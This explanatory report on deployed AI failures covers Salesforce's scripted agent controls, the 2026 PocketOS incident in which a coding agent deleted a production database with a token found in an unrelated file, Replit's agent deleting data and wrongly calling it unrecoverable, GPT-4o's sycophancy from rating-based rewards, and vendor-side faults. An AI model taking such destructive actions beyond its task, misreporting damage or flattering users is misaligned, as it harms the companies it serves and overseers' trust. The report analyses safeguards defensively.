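The model plays no part in this. If the software also closes any case after 24 hours without a message, the trigger covers customers who leave without saying goodbye. But if the model decides when to close a case, the survey still depends on the model, and a case it fails to close produces no survey.

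The position of the code also matters, because Agent Script runs one block of code before the model and another after it. The first block runs again after every new message and every tool call, so without the "survey_sent" check, a customer could receive several surveys in one conversation. The software skips the second block when the model shows certain tool results directly to the customer, so a survey placed there could still go missing. A trigger on the case record avoids both problems.

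Even this trigger guarantees only that the software tries to send the survey. The email can still bounce, but the software can record the failure and try again.

### Tests of workflows outside the model

The survey is a single step, but many support procedures require several steps in the right order. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested three ways of keeping an agent to such a procedure, using the newer airline test that OpenRouter runs and the companion retail and telecom tests. GPT-5.4 had to complete each task correctly in all four attempts.

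| Tasks | Policy in the prompt only | Plus a check on actions that change data | Plus a tracker that follows the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The tracker is a second model that compares the conversation with a flowchart of the company's policy and gives the agent the next step. It helped by far the most in telecom, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the result in that order. Many of these steps change no data, so a check on actions cannot catch a skipped one. The tracker hardly helped in retail, where policies rarely prescribe an order.

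Kang and colleagues also put the flowchart in the agent's own prompt and removed the tracker. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent got 32.5% right in all four attempts, compared with 67.5% when the tracker followed the workflow. On retail tasks, the flowchart made the agent worse than the plain policy did. So the benefit came mainly from tracking progress outside the agent. (The tracker can also make mistakes, and an agent can override it by immediately repeating a blocked action.)

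In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt containing a whole support procedure with code that gave the model one step at a time. They work for Observe.AI, which runs step-by-step systems of this kind for call centres. GPT-4o scored 0.56 with the single prompt and 0.72 with the code, where 1 meant the agent used the right tools in the right order with the right details. The code made almost no difference when everything went to plan. But when a tool failed, the code raised GPT-4o's score from 0.51 to 0.86 by stopping the agent from continuing as if the tool had worked.

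### The cost of a script

A scripted chatbot can handle only the situations its author foresaw. In their guide to Agentforce, Kharrat and van Leuken describe how older chatbots follow a fixed tree of questions and answers, and fail when a customer says something that matches none of the branches. A Vivint customer might ask in one message why a camera is offline, whether Friday's technician could look at it, and whether a tenant can take over the bill. A language model can usually make sense of all three questions, but a script written for one of them may ignore the other two.

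The survey trigger has this weakness too. It sends a survey to everyone whose case closes, including a customer who has just reported a burglary. A model might have held the survey back because of the timing. The company can write exceptions only for situations it thinks of, and each one adds code to test and maintain. Mui warns that such rules can become an unmanageable tangle that a company has to rewrite whenever it adds a product.

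ByteByteGo suggests that logic that a company can draw as a flowchart should probably be code. By this test, the survey, the identity check and the transfer limit belong in code, and the model should work out what an upset customer wants. The company still needs a person for requests that suit neither code nor the model.

### Lost trust or more control

Salesforce denied that it was retreating from language models. Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, said the aim was greater control over how agents work. He said that "the LLM alone is not sufficient" and that 90% consistency is unacceptable in industries such as finance and healthcare.

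This reply doesn't contradict the executives' remarks in The Information. Thattai also said that models can reason less consistently as workflows become more complex, which is a good reason both to trust them less on their own and to want more control.

Salesforce has a commercial interest in this argument. Thattai said a model needs to be supplemented with access to company data, reliable execution of processes, and governance, all of which Salesforce sells. The models that direct its agents come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who thought a model was enough would have less reason to pay for Agentforce, which was on course for more than $500 million in annual revenue. Salesforce's statement *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) says that language models can't get from an impressive demonstration to dependable use by themselves, and presents the company's products as the solution.

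The claim may still be right. Kang and colleagues, two of whom work only at the Korean university KAIST, did not use Salesforce's software and still found large gains from tracking a workflow outside the agent. But their results support external controls in general rather than any one vendor's version. A company could write the survey trigger in almost any customer database.

### What Vivint has reported since

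Vivint's agent, AVA, went live for some customers in June 2025. According to Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night*, it now resolves 20% of cases without human help, and the number of chats has grown by 28%. Vivint is extending it to phone calls, which make up about 80% of its customer service.

According to Salesforce's account, the agent early on didn't reliably pass customers to a person when they asked for one, and it sometimes assumed their feedback instead of asking for it. Vivint's team worked on both problems by revising the instructions and monitoring real conversations. The account doesn't mention the triggers that The Information described, or how often surveys went missing before and after the fix. Without those figures, it's hard to tell from the 20% resolution rate whether the agent now completes every step.

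## A coding agent that deleted a production database (PocketOS, 2026)

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database without being asked to. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier.

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X written by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, has published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the main events but not on who was to blame.

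### The deletion

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers get them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. This usually means that a system has rejected a password or key. According to Crane, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, on Railway's servers instead of stopping to report the problem.

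To do that, it needed an access token, a kind of password that one program uses to identify itself to another. (These are different from the tokens of text that a model writes.) The agent found one in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's systems accepted it for any operation, including deletion.

The agent then sent a single command, "volumeDelete", with the volume's ID through Railway's API, the interface that programs use instead of the dashboard. Railway's server checked that the access token was valid and deleted the volume, which held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The deletion, which Crane says took nine seconds, also removed the backups.

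This happened on Friday, April 24. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies it was Saturday, the day Crane published his post. But Crane mentions a "Friday afternoon" and says an April 23 announcement came the day before, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives April 24.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the newest one it could find. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

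### The recovery

Railway still had the data and restored it on the Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane confirmed this. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and he quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case of fires or hardware failures. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane was wrong that the loss was permanent, but he had no way of knowing that, and Railway took two days to find the backup, which is too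 long for a company to plan around.

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the API the agent used didn't. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed the rules it had broken and the checks it had skipped, and said "I violated every principle I was given". It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a written confession, and many headlines repeated it.

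The agent's apology is poor evidence of why it acted. The model's context included the rules, the command and a question about what went wrong, so it was very likely to apologise and cite the rules, whether or not this explained its action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that agents can be sycophantic.

Parts of the agent's reply could be checked against a log of its actions, which would show whether it opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command. The log couldn't confirm that it "guessed". Crane's post contains the command and the reply, but no log of the steps in between.

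One of the rules quoted in the reply forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. Most human programmers would understand that the rule's purpose covers databases too, even though its wording doesn't. A better-worded rule might have helped, but nothing would have enforced it.

### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than the model. He points out that PocketOS was using the most capable model on sale, with explicit safety rules, so he can't be faulted for not buying a better one. Abdelwahab puts more of the blame on the agent, which nobody had told to delete anything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*).

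Cursor advertised safeguards against this kind of accident. Crane quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails", which can stop commands that might destroy a production environment, and mentions its Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. He also lists earlier failures, including a bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had switched these safeguards on or let the agent run commands without asking, so it's impossible to tell whether the safeguards failed or were not in use.

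Railway admitted that its API lacked the dashboard's delay. The two accounts conflict over the access token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

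Both could be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary access tokens restrict where a token works but not which operations it can perform. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live product, even a token limited to PocketOS's production environment could presumably have deleted the production volume.

In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs faults PocketOS for letting the agent work with production-level access. The company had also left a powerful access token in a file that the agent could read, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

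Crane has contacted lawyers, so a court might one day have to divide the blame. But the accident depended on all of these weaknesses, and fixing any one of them could have prevented it or made it much less serious.

### Five controls and the links they break

| Control | Who can add it | What would probably have happened on April 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production credentials | PocketOS | The agent finds no access token that works on production. |
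| Narrow permissions | Railway and PocketOS | Railway refuses the command, because the access token covers only domains. |
| Approval for irreversible steps | Cursor or Railway | The command waits until a person has read it. |
| Delayed deletion | Railway | The database goes offline, and PocketOS undoes the deletion that afternoon. |
| Separate backups | PocketOS | PocketOS restores a recent copy from somewhere else. |

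Separate credentials stop this sequence of events at the earliest point. PocketOS had a staging environment, but an agent working in staging isn't confined to it if it can read a production password. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account or running it on a machine that holds only test credentials.

Narrow permissions are a deterministic control, so they work even if the agent finds an access token. But they depend on the person who creates the token, who is often in a hurry and picks whichever option works first.

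Delayed deletion doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do wrong. The agent can delete things freely, and people have 48 hours to object. PocketOS would have had plenty of time, because Crane noticed the loss almost at once. But if an agent deletes an archive that people open once a month, the 48 hours will probably pass before anyone notices. Railway's delay also applies only to deleting a whole volume, so it wouldn't help if an agent logged in to the database and emptied its tables.

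The delay can confuse people, too. In the Railway forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions weren't working, because the volumes were still listed after Railway's software had reported success. Railway replied that the deletion was still in its 48-hour delay. The user had kept repeating the command, and an agent could easily make the same mistake.

Separate backups are needed when every other safeguard has failed. Their age determines how much data a company loses, so with a daily copy PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. The copy also needs its own credentials, because if one access token can delete both the database and the backup, one or two commands will still destroy everything.

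### What approval costs

Requiring a developer to approve every command is the most obvious remedy and the most time-consuming. If a coding agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon and the developer takes 15 seconds to read and approve each, the approvals take 50 minutes, and the developer can't concentrate on anything else in between. If only two of the commands are irreversible and the software requires approval for only those, the approvals take 30 seconds.

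Asking for approval less often also makes each approval more useful, because someone who has approved 199 harmless commands is likely to approve the next one without reading it.

The command at PocketOS identified the volume only by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb", so even a careful developer might well have approved it if they thought the agent was working in staging. Crane suggests a warning that the volume contains production data, which would have been much harder to miss. Railway is better placed than Cursor to provide this warning because it knows which service is using the volume. A check at Railway would also cover every route to the deletion, whereas a check in Cursor has to recognise the dangerous command first.

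Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that standard because an agent can type the name too. A text message to someone's phone meets it, but an email does only if the agent has no access to the inbox.

### Typed action contracts

All of these controls restrict an agent that can otherwise do anything its credentials allow. A company can also limit the agent to a list of permitted actions. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes such a system, built on "typed action contracts".

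A contract describes one action, such as creating a client record. It specifies the inputs and their types (an email address, a date, a number), who may use the action, what counts as valid, and which function in the company's own software carries it out. When a user makes a request, the system works through these steps:

1. The software checks which actions this user has permission for, and shows the model only those.
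2. The model picks an action and fills in the inputs.
3. Ordinary code checks the permission again, looks for missing inputs and applies the same rules as the company's normal forms.
4. If the request could refer to more than one record, the software asks the user to choose.
5. If the action is sensitive or has several steps, the user confirms the plan.
6. The company's own software makes the change.

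Sohail and Haider tested the system with GPT-4o mini in a business application for managing clients. They wrote 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke an error, and ran each one with the full system and again with the permission filter, input checks and confirmation step switched off.

| | Full system | Three protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions | 0 | 2 |
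| Time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |
| Tasks that needed a person after the first request | 32% | 0% |

Both unsafe actions changed the wrong record. In one task, a user asked to change the phone number for "John", but the database had three clients with that name. Without the protections, the model picked the wrong one, changed his number and reported success. The application's own security couldn't catch this, because the user had permission to edit all three clients and the new number was valid. With the full system, the software listed the three Johns and asked the user which one to change.

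The model completed fewer tasks when it had more freedom, partly because the error messages were less informative. With the checks on, they listed exactly which inputs were missing, and the model asked the user for them. Without the checks, it received only "Failed to create client" and guessed, and in one example it needed three rounds instead of one. Every task with several steps also failed without the confirmation step, because the model sent all the actions in quick succession. That problem may be specific to this application, and software that ran the actions in order might have fixed it without involving a person.

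Sohail and Haider's test of their own system was small, and they ran each task only once per configuration. If the protections made no difference to safety, both unsafe actions would occur in the unprotected runs by chance about a quarter of the time. They reasonably argue that the parts enforced by ordinary code, such as the permission filter, don't need repeated runs. But the step that detects ambiguous names depends partly on the model, and it worked in only three of four cases.

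The need for a person is a bigger burden than the extra second and a half per action. If a company handled 1,000 requests a day and 32% of them needed 30 seconds of someone's time, that person would spend 2 hours and 40 minutes a day on them. Everyday requests would probably need less help than tasks written to cause trouble. Somebody also has to write the contracts correctly. A missing default value in one contract made the system reject five valid attempts in a row.

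A contract for staging work at PocketOS might have let the agent replace a staging password or restart a test server, but not delete volumes. However, a contract protects a company only if the agent has no other way to act. Cursor's agent could read files and run arbitrary commands, so it could have bypassed the contract and sent Railway the same command. Coding agents are useful largely because they have this freedom, so contracts are better suited to airline customer support than to coding.

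### Whether the pattern repeats

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. As at PocketOS, the agent had been given an instruction that nothing enforced, test work could reach live data, and the agent's account of the damage was unreliable.

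The Swedish broadcaster TV4 is a much weaker example. On October 14, 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 later blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports TV4's denial that a rogue agent was responsible. Unless better evidence appears, this shouldn't count as an AI accident. The incident still shows the value of a working backup, because the show needs a complete re-edit and its premiere has moved to 2027.

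Other reports from 2026 fit the pattern better. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes and then apologised.

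These cases show that the accident can happen again with newer models, but not how often, because people post about the agent that destroyed their database and rarely about the thousands of sessions in which an agent cleaned up the right files.

### How firms limited their agents in 2026

In addition to the 48-hour delay, Railway steers customers towards a connection built for agents. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent can access and gets a token that soon expires. The agent can use only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true at most for agents using that connection, because an old access token in a forgotten file still works outside it.

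Railway also has its own agent, which prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. Its Guardrails feature lets a company's administrators block everyone else from taking certain actions. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, Guardrails covered only public web domains and network connections, so it would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS.

Sohail and Haider cite the database company MongoDB, which advises "graduated authority levels", so that an agent starts with little power and gains more over time. They also cite research by the consultancy KPMG, which found that organisations expanding their use of agents want limits that apply while the agent is running, with people involved in the decisions. MongoDB and KPMG both sell to companies that are adopting agents, and those companies don't necessarily follow their recommendations.

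The automatic review that OpenAI introduced in October saves people's attention by leaving approvals to a second model, but that model can also make mistakes. A company could reasonably let it handle routine requests and have a person review the few actions that can't be undone.

Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. He had thought he was protected. He thinks the tools agents now use were all built on the assumption that a human would be involved.

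## Model behaviour that changed on the vendor's side (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025)

A product can also start to behave differently because the vendor has changed something, and two vendors explained such changes in detail in 2025. OpenAI had retrained a model and got a result it didn't want. Anthropic had introduced faults into the servers that ran its models, without changing the models themselves.

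### The update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

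OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, published on May 2, described the training. In the last stage of tuning, software scores a model's replies on several reward signals and makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

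Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published how much each signal counts.)

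OpenAI's update trained the model partly on user ratings, which is reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

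The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and chat. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-release test for it.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to this vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

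The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback it had just added to training. A model that has learned to flatter people for better ratings will probably do well on a test that counts those ratings.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when the metrics look good. Until then it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update beforehand, because it expected the change to be subtle. Customers therefore had no particular reason to check their own results that week.

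In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was reportedly less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two other respects. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that it wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

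### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Users began complaining about worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what the engineers found.

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
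| Misrouting | August 5 | Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | A wrong setting gave high probabilities to tokens that should be rare. | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Lost tokens | August 25 or 26 | A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes missed the best one. | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

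The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers accidentally increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the other two faults affected.

The 16% was spread unevenly. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. For customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at only 0.18%.

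A workaround had hidden the third fault for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the shortcut. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

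### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try changes, and released them to small groups first. The benchmarks didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had reported them. The complaints didn't point to any one cause because three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms.

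Misrouting that affects only 0.8% of requests is also hard to detect. Someone who sent 200 separate test requests during the first weeks had about a 20% chance of seeing none misrouted (0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20). On average, one or two would have been misrouted, and even those might have received acceptable answers.

Anthropic says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. It has developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, since a test on a separate copy can't detect a routing error.

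### Changes to the product around the model

Anthropic published a comparable account in 2026, after Claude Code users had complained for weeks. This time the model and the API were both unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. Most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after complaints.
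- On March 26, it tried to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again on every turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly lacked a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. It removed the line four days later.

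The system prompt line had passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they removed prompt lines one by one and used a broader set of tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

A company that called the API with its own prompts would have seen none of this, though its programmers might still have had a difficult month.

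### What a customer can't see or keep

A company that uses a vendor's model through an API sees only the text it sends and the text that comes back. It can't compare today's weights with last month's or look at the server that handled a request. If answers get worse, it can't easily tell whether the vendor changed something, the variation is ordinary randomness, or customers are making harder requests.

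Vendors also retire old versions, because the cost and complexity of running them grow roughly in proportion to their number, as Anthropic explains.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to the current policy in its *Model deprecations*. It emails customers who use the model on its own API, and requests for the model fail after the retirement date. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, announced its retirement on September 30, 2026, and shut it down on November 30. Claude Fable 5.2 is due to stay available until at least November 9, 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they offer.

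The notice that vendors give before retiring a model can also change. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set the notice period at six months or more, but that month the company gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 76 days.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews. Yet on October 14, 2026, it gave customers three months to stop using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When a model is retired, its fine-tuned versions also become unavailable. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, so a company may be unable to repeat its fine-tuning there on a replacement model.

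### Fixing a version

Requesting a fixed version by name protects a company from updates like the one to GPT-4o, but some names don't refer to a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "chat-latest" points to the newest model that ChatGPT's paying users have, and OpenAI regularly changes which model it points to. A shop that used this name would get each new ChatGPT personality on the day of its release. OpenAI recommends other models for products.

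Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from servers running the right model badly, so customers who requested a fixed version could still get worse answers.

### What 200 test cases can detect

A company can run a private test set on both versions before it switches. Suppose the shop has 200 past support cases with known correct outcomes. The old version gets 192 right, or 96%, and the new version gets 182, or 91%.

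If we treat the cases as a random sample of the shop's work, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 1.4 percentage points for the old version and 2.0 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.4² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.4 points

The 95% confidence interval for the five-point drop runs from about 0.2 to 9.8 points. The new version is probably worse at this shop's cases, but the test is too imprecise to show whether it is slightly or much worse.

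The shop can learn more from the same results by comparing the two versions case by case. If the versions were equally good, each case on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one. The total drop is ten cases in every row of this table, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

| Only the old version is right | Only the new version is right | Chance of so uneven a split if the versions are equally good |
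|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 0 cases | 0.2% |
| 12 cases | 2 cases | 1.3% |
| 18 cases | 8 cases | 7.6% |

In the first row, the new version fixes nothing and breaks ten cases, which is unlikely to be luck. In the last row, it fixes all eight old failures but breaks 18 other cases, so the shop should test more before drawing a conclusion. It should also run each case several times, because the old version might well score 95% or 97% on another day.

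Detecting a smaller drop takes far more cases. Without the case-by-case comparison, the shop would need about 900 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 93%, and about 6,700 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 95%.

Rare but serious failures are even harder to detect. If the new version makes a ruinous promise in one conversation out of 500, there is a two-thirds chance that no such promise will appear in 200 test cases.

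The test also can't detect anything the shop doesn't score. If the test checks only whether the refund decision was right, a bot that has started flattering every customer will still get 96%. The shop could add cases in which a customer confidently states a false rule and check whether the bot agrees.

Someone should then read the failures. If all ten new failures involve gift cards, adding a line to the prompt may fix them. But even one refund of €5,000 on a €50 order might be reason enough not to switch.

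OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test replacement models before switching. The shop should keep its test cases in its own files, because OpenAI plans to close its Evals testing tool on November 30, 2026.

### Sampling live conversations

A test before switching can't catch a fault that starts afterwards, so the shop also has to check some of its live conversations. Suppose it reviews 50 a day. If 96% of conversations are correct, it should find about two bad ones a day. If that falls to 91%, it should find four or five. One day's count isn't enough to show a fall, because even at 96% there will sometimes be four bad ones by chance. But over a week the reviewers would find about 32 instead of the usual 14, which is very unlikely to be chance.

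This would not have revealed the early misrouting at Anthropic. At that stage 0.8% of requests were misrouted, so even if every one of those had failed, the weekly count would have risen only from 14 to about 17.

Software can check every answer for the more obvious faults. A few lines of code can flag Thai characters in a reply to an English question, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The shop should also rerun its fixed test set on the live system every week or so. The questions stay the same, so a lower score can't be due to customers asking harder ones.

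Vendors' status pages are of limited use. One example is OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice about its GPT-6.1 Sol model. In the first entry, on October 27, OpenAI wrote only that it was investigating a potential issue. Customers couldn't tell from this whether the answers were worse or merely slow.

### A second supplier

A company can also prepare a second vendor's model and switch to it when the first one changes or fails. This takes continuing work, because prompts that suit one model may not suit another. Even Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each new release of its models. The shop would have to run its test set on both vendors' models, and again whenever either model changed.

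Rival services can also fail at the same time. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the three services had overlapping outages within about three hours on September 3, 2026, though some of Claude's models kept working throughout. The article suggests that they may share cloud services, but none of the companies gave a clear cause. Users switching from one service may also have helped to overload the next.

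Renting the same model through a second cloud may be a cheaper option. Two of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 didn't affect Amazon's or Google's platforms, and the prompts would need little or no change. A second cloud doesn't help if the vendor retires the model everywhere.

### The faults in a fixed version

Updates also remove faults, and a company that stays on an old version keeps that version's faults. A shop that stayed with Claude 3 Haiku for stability would have missed the sharp fall in rule-breaking that the Princeton study found in newer models.

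GPT-4o had devoted users who campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model was especially prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign was a sign of the problem. The claim about the campaign goes too far, since people can have good reasons to prefer a familiar tool. But the rollback in April 2025 restored an earlier GPT-4o that was less sycophantic than the update, though not necessarily free of sycophancy.

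Waiting to upgrade also means more changes arrive at once. A company that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 until it was retired, then moved to the recommended replacement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, skipped Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. If its results changed, the cause could have been in any of three releases, and the company could no longer run the old version to compare. It would have done better to test each new version soon after release, while the old one still worked, and to try it on a small share of customers first.

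## Fine-tuning experiments that weakened a model's safety training

Companies can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on their own examples. Since 2023, several research groups have found that this can undo part of the developer's safety tuning, even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

### How safety tuning works

Developers typically tune a model for safety in four steps:

1. The model trains on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests.
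2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Another model can do the picking instead, by following written principles such as "prefer the answer that helps a criminal less". Anthropic calls its version of this constitutional AI.
3. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, called the reward. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + exp(b − a)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
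4. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

When people do the picking, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists it as one of the usual methods, along with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the main model's probabilities directly from the comparisons, without a reward model.

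In the fourth step, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

- r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x.
- E means the average over many requests and the answers the model writes to them.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model, a copy from before this step.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. It is zero if they are identical.
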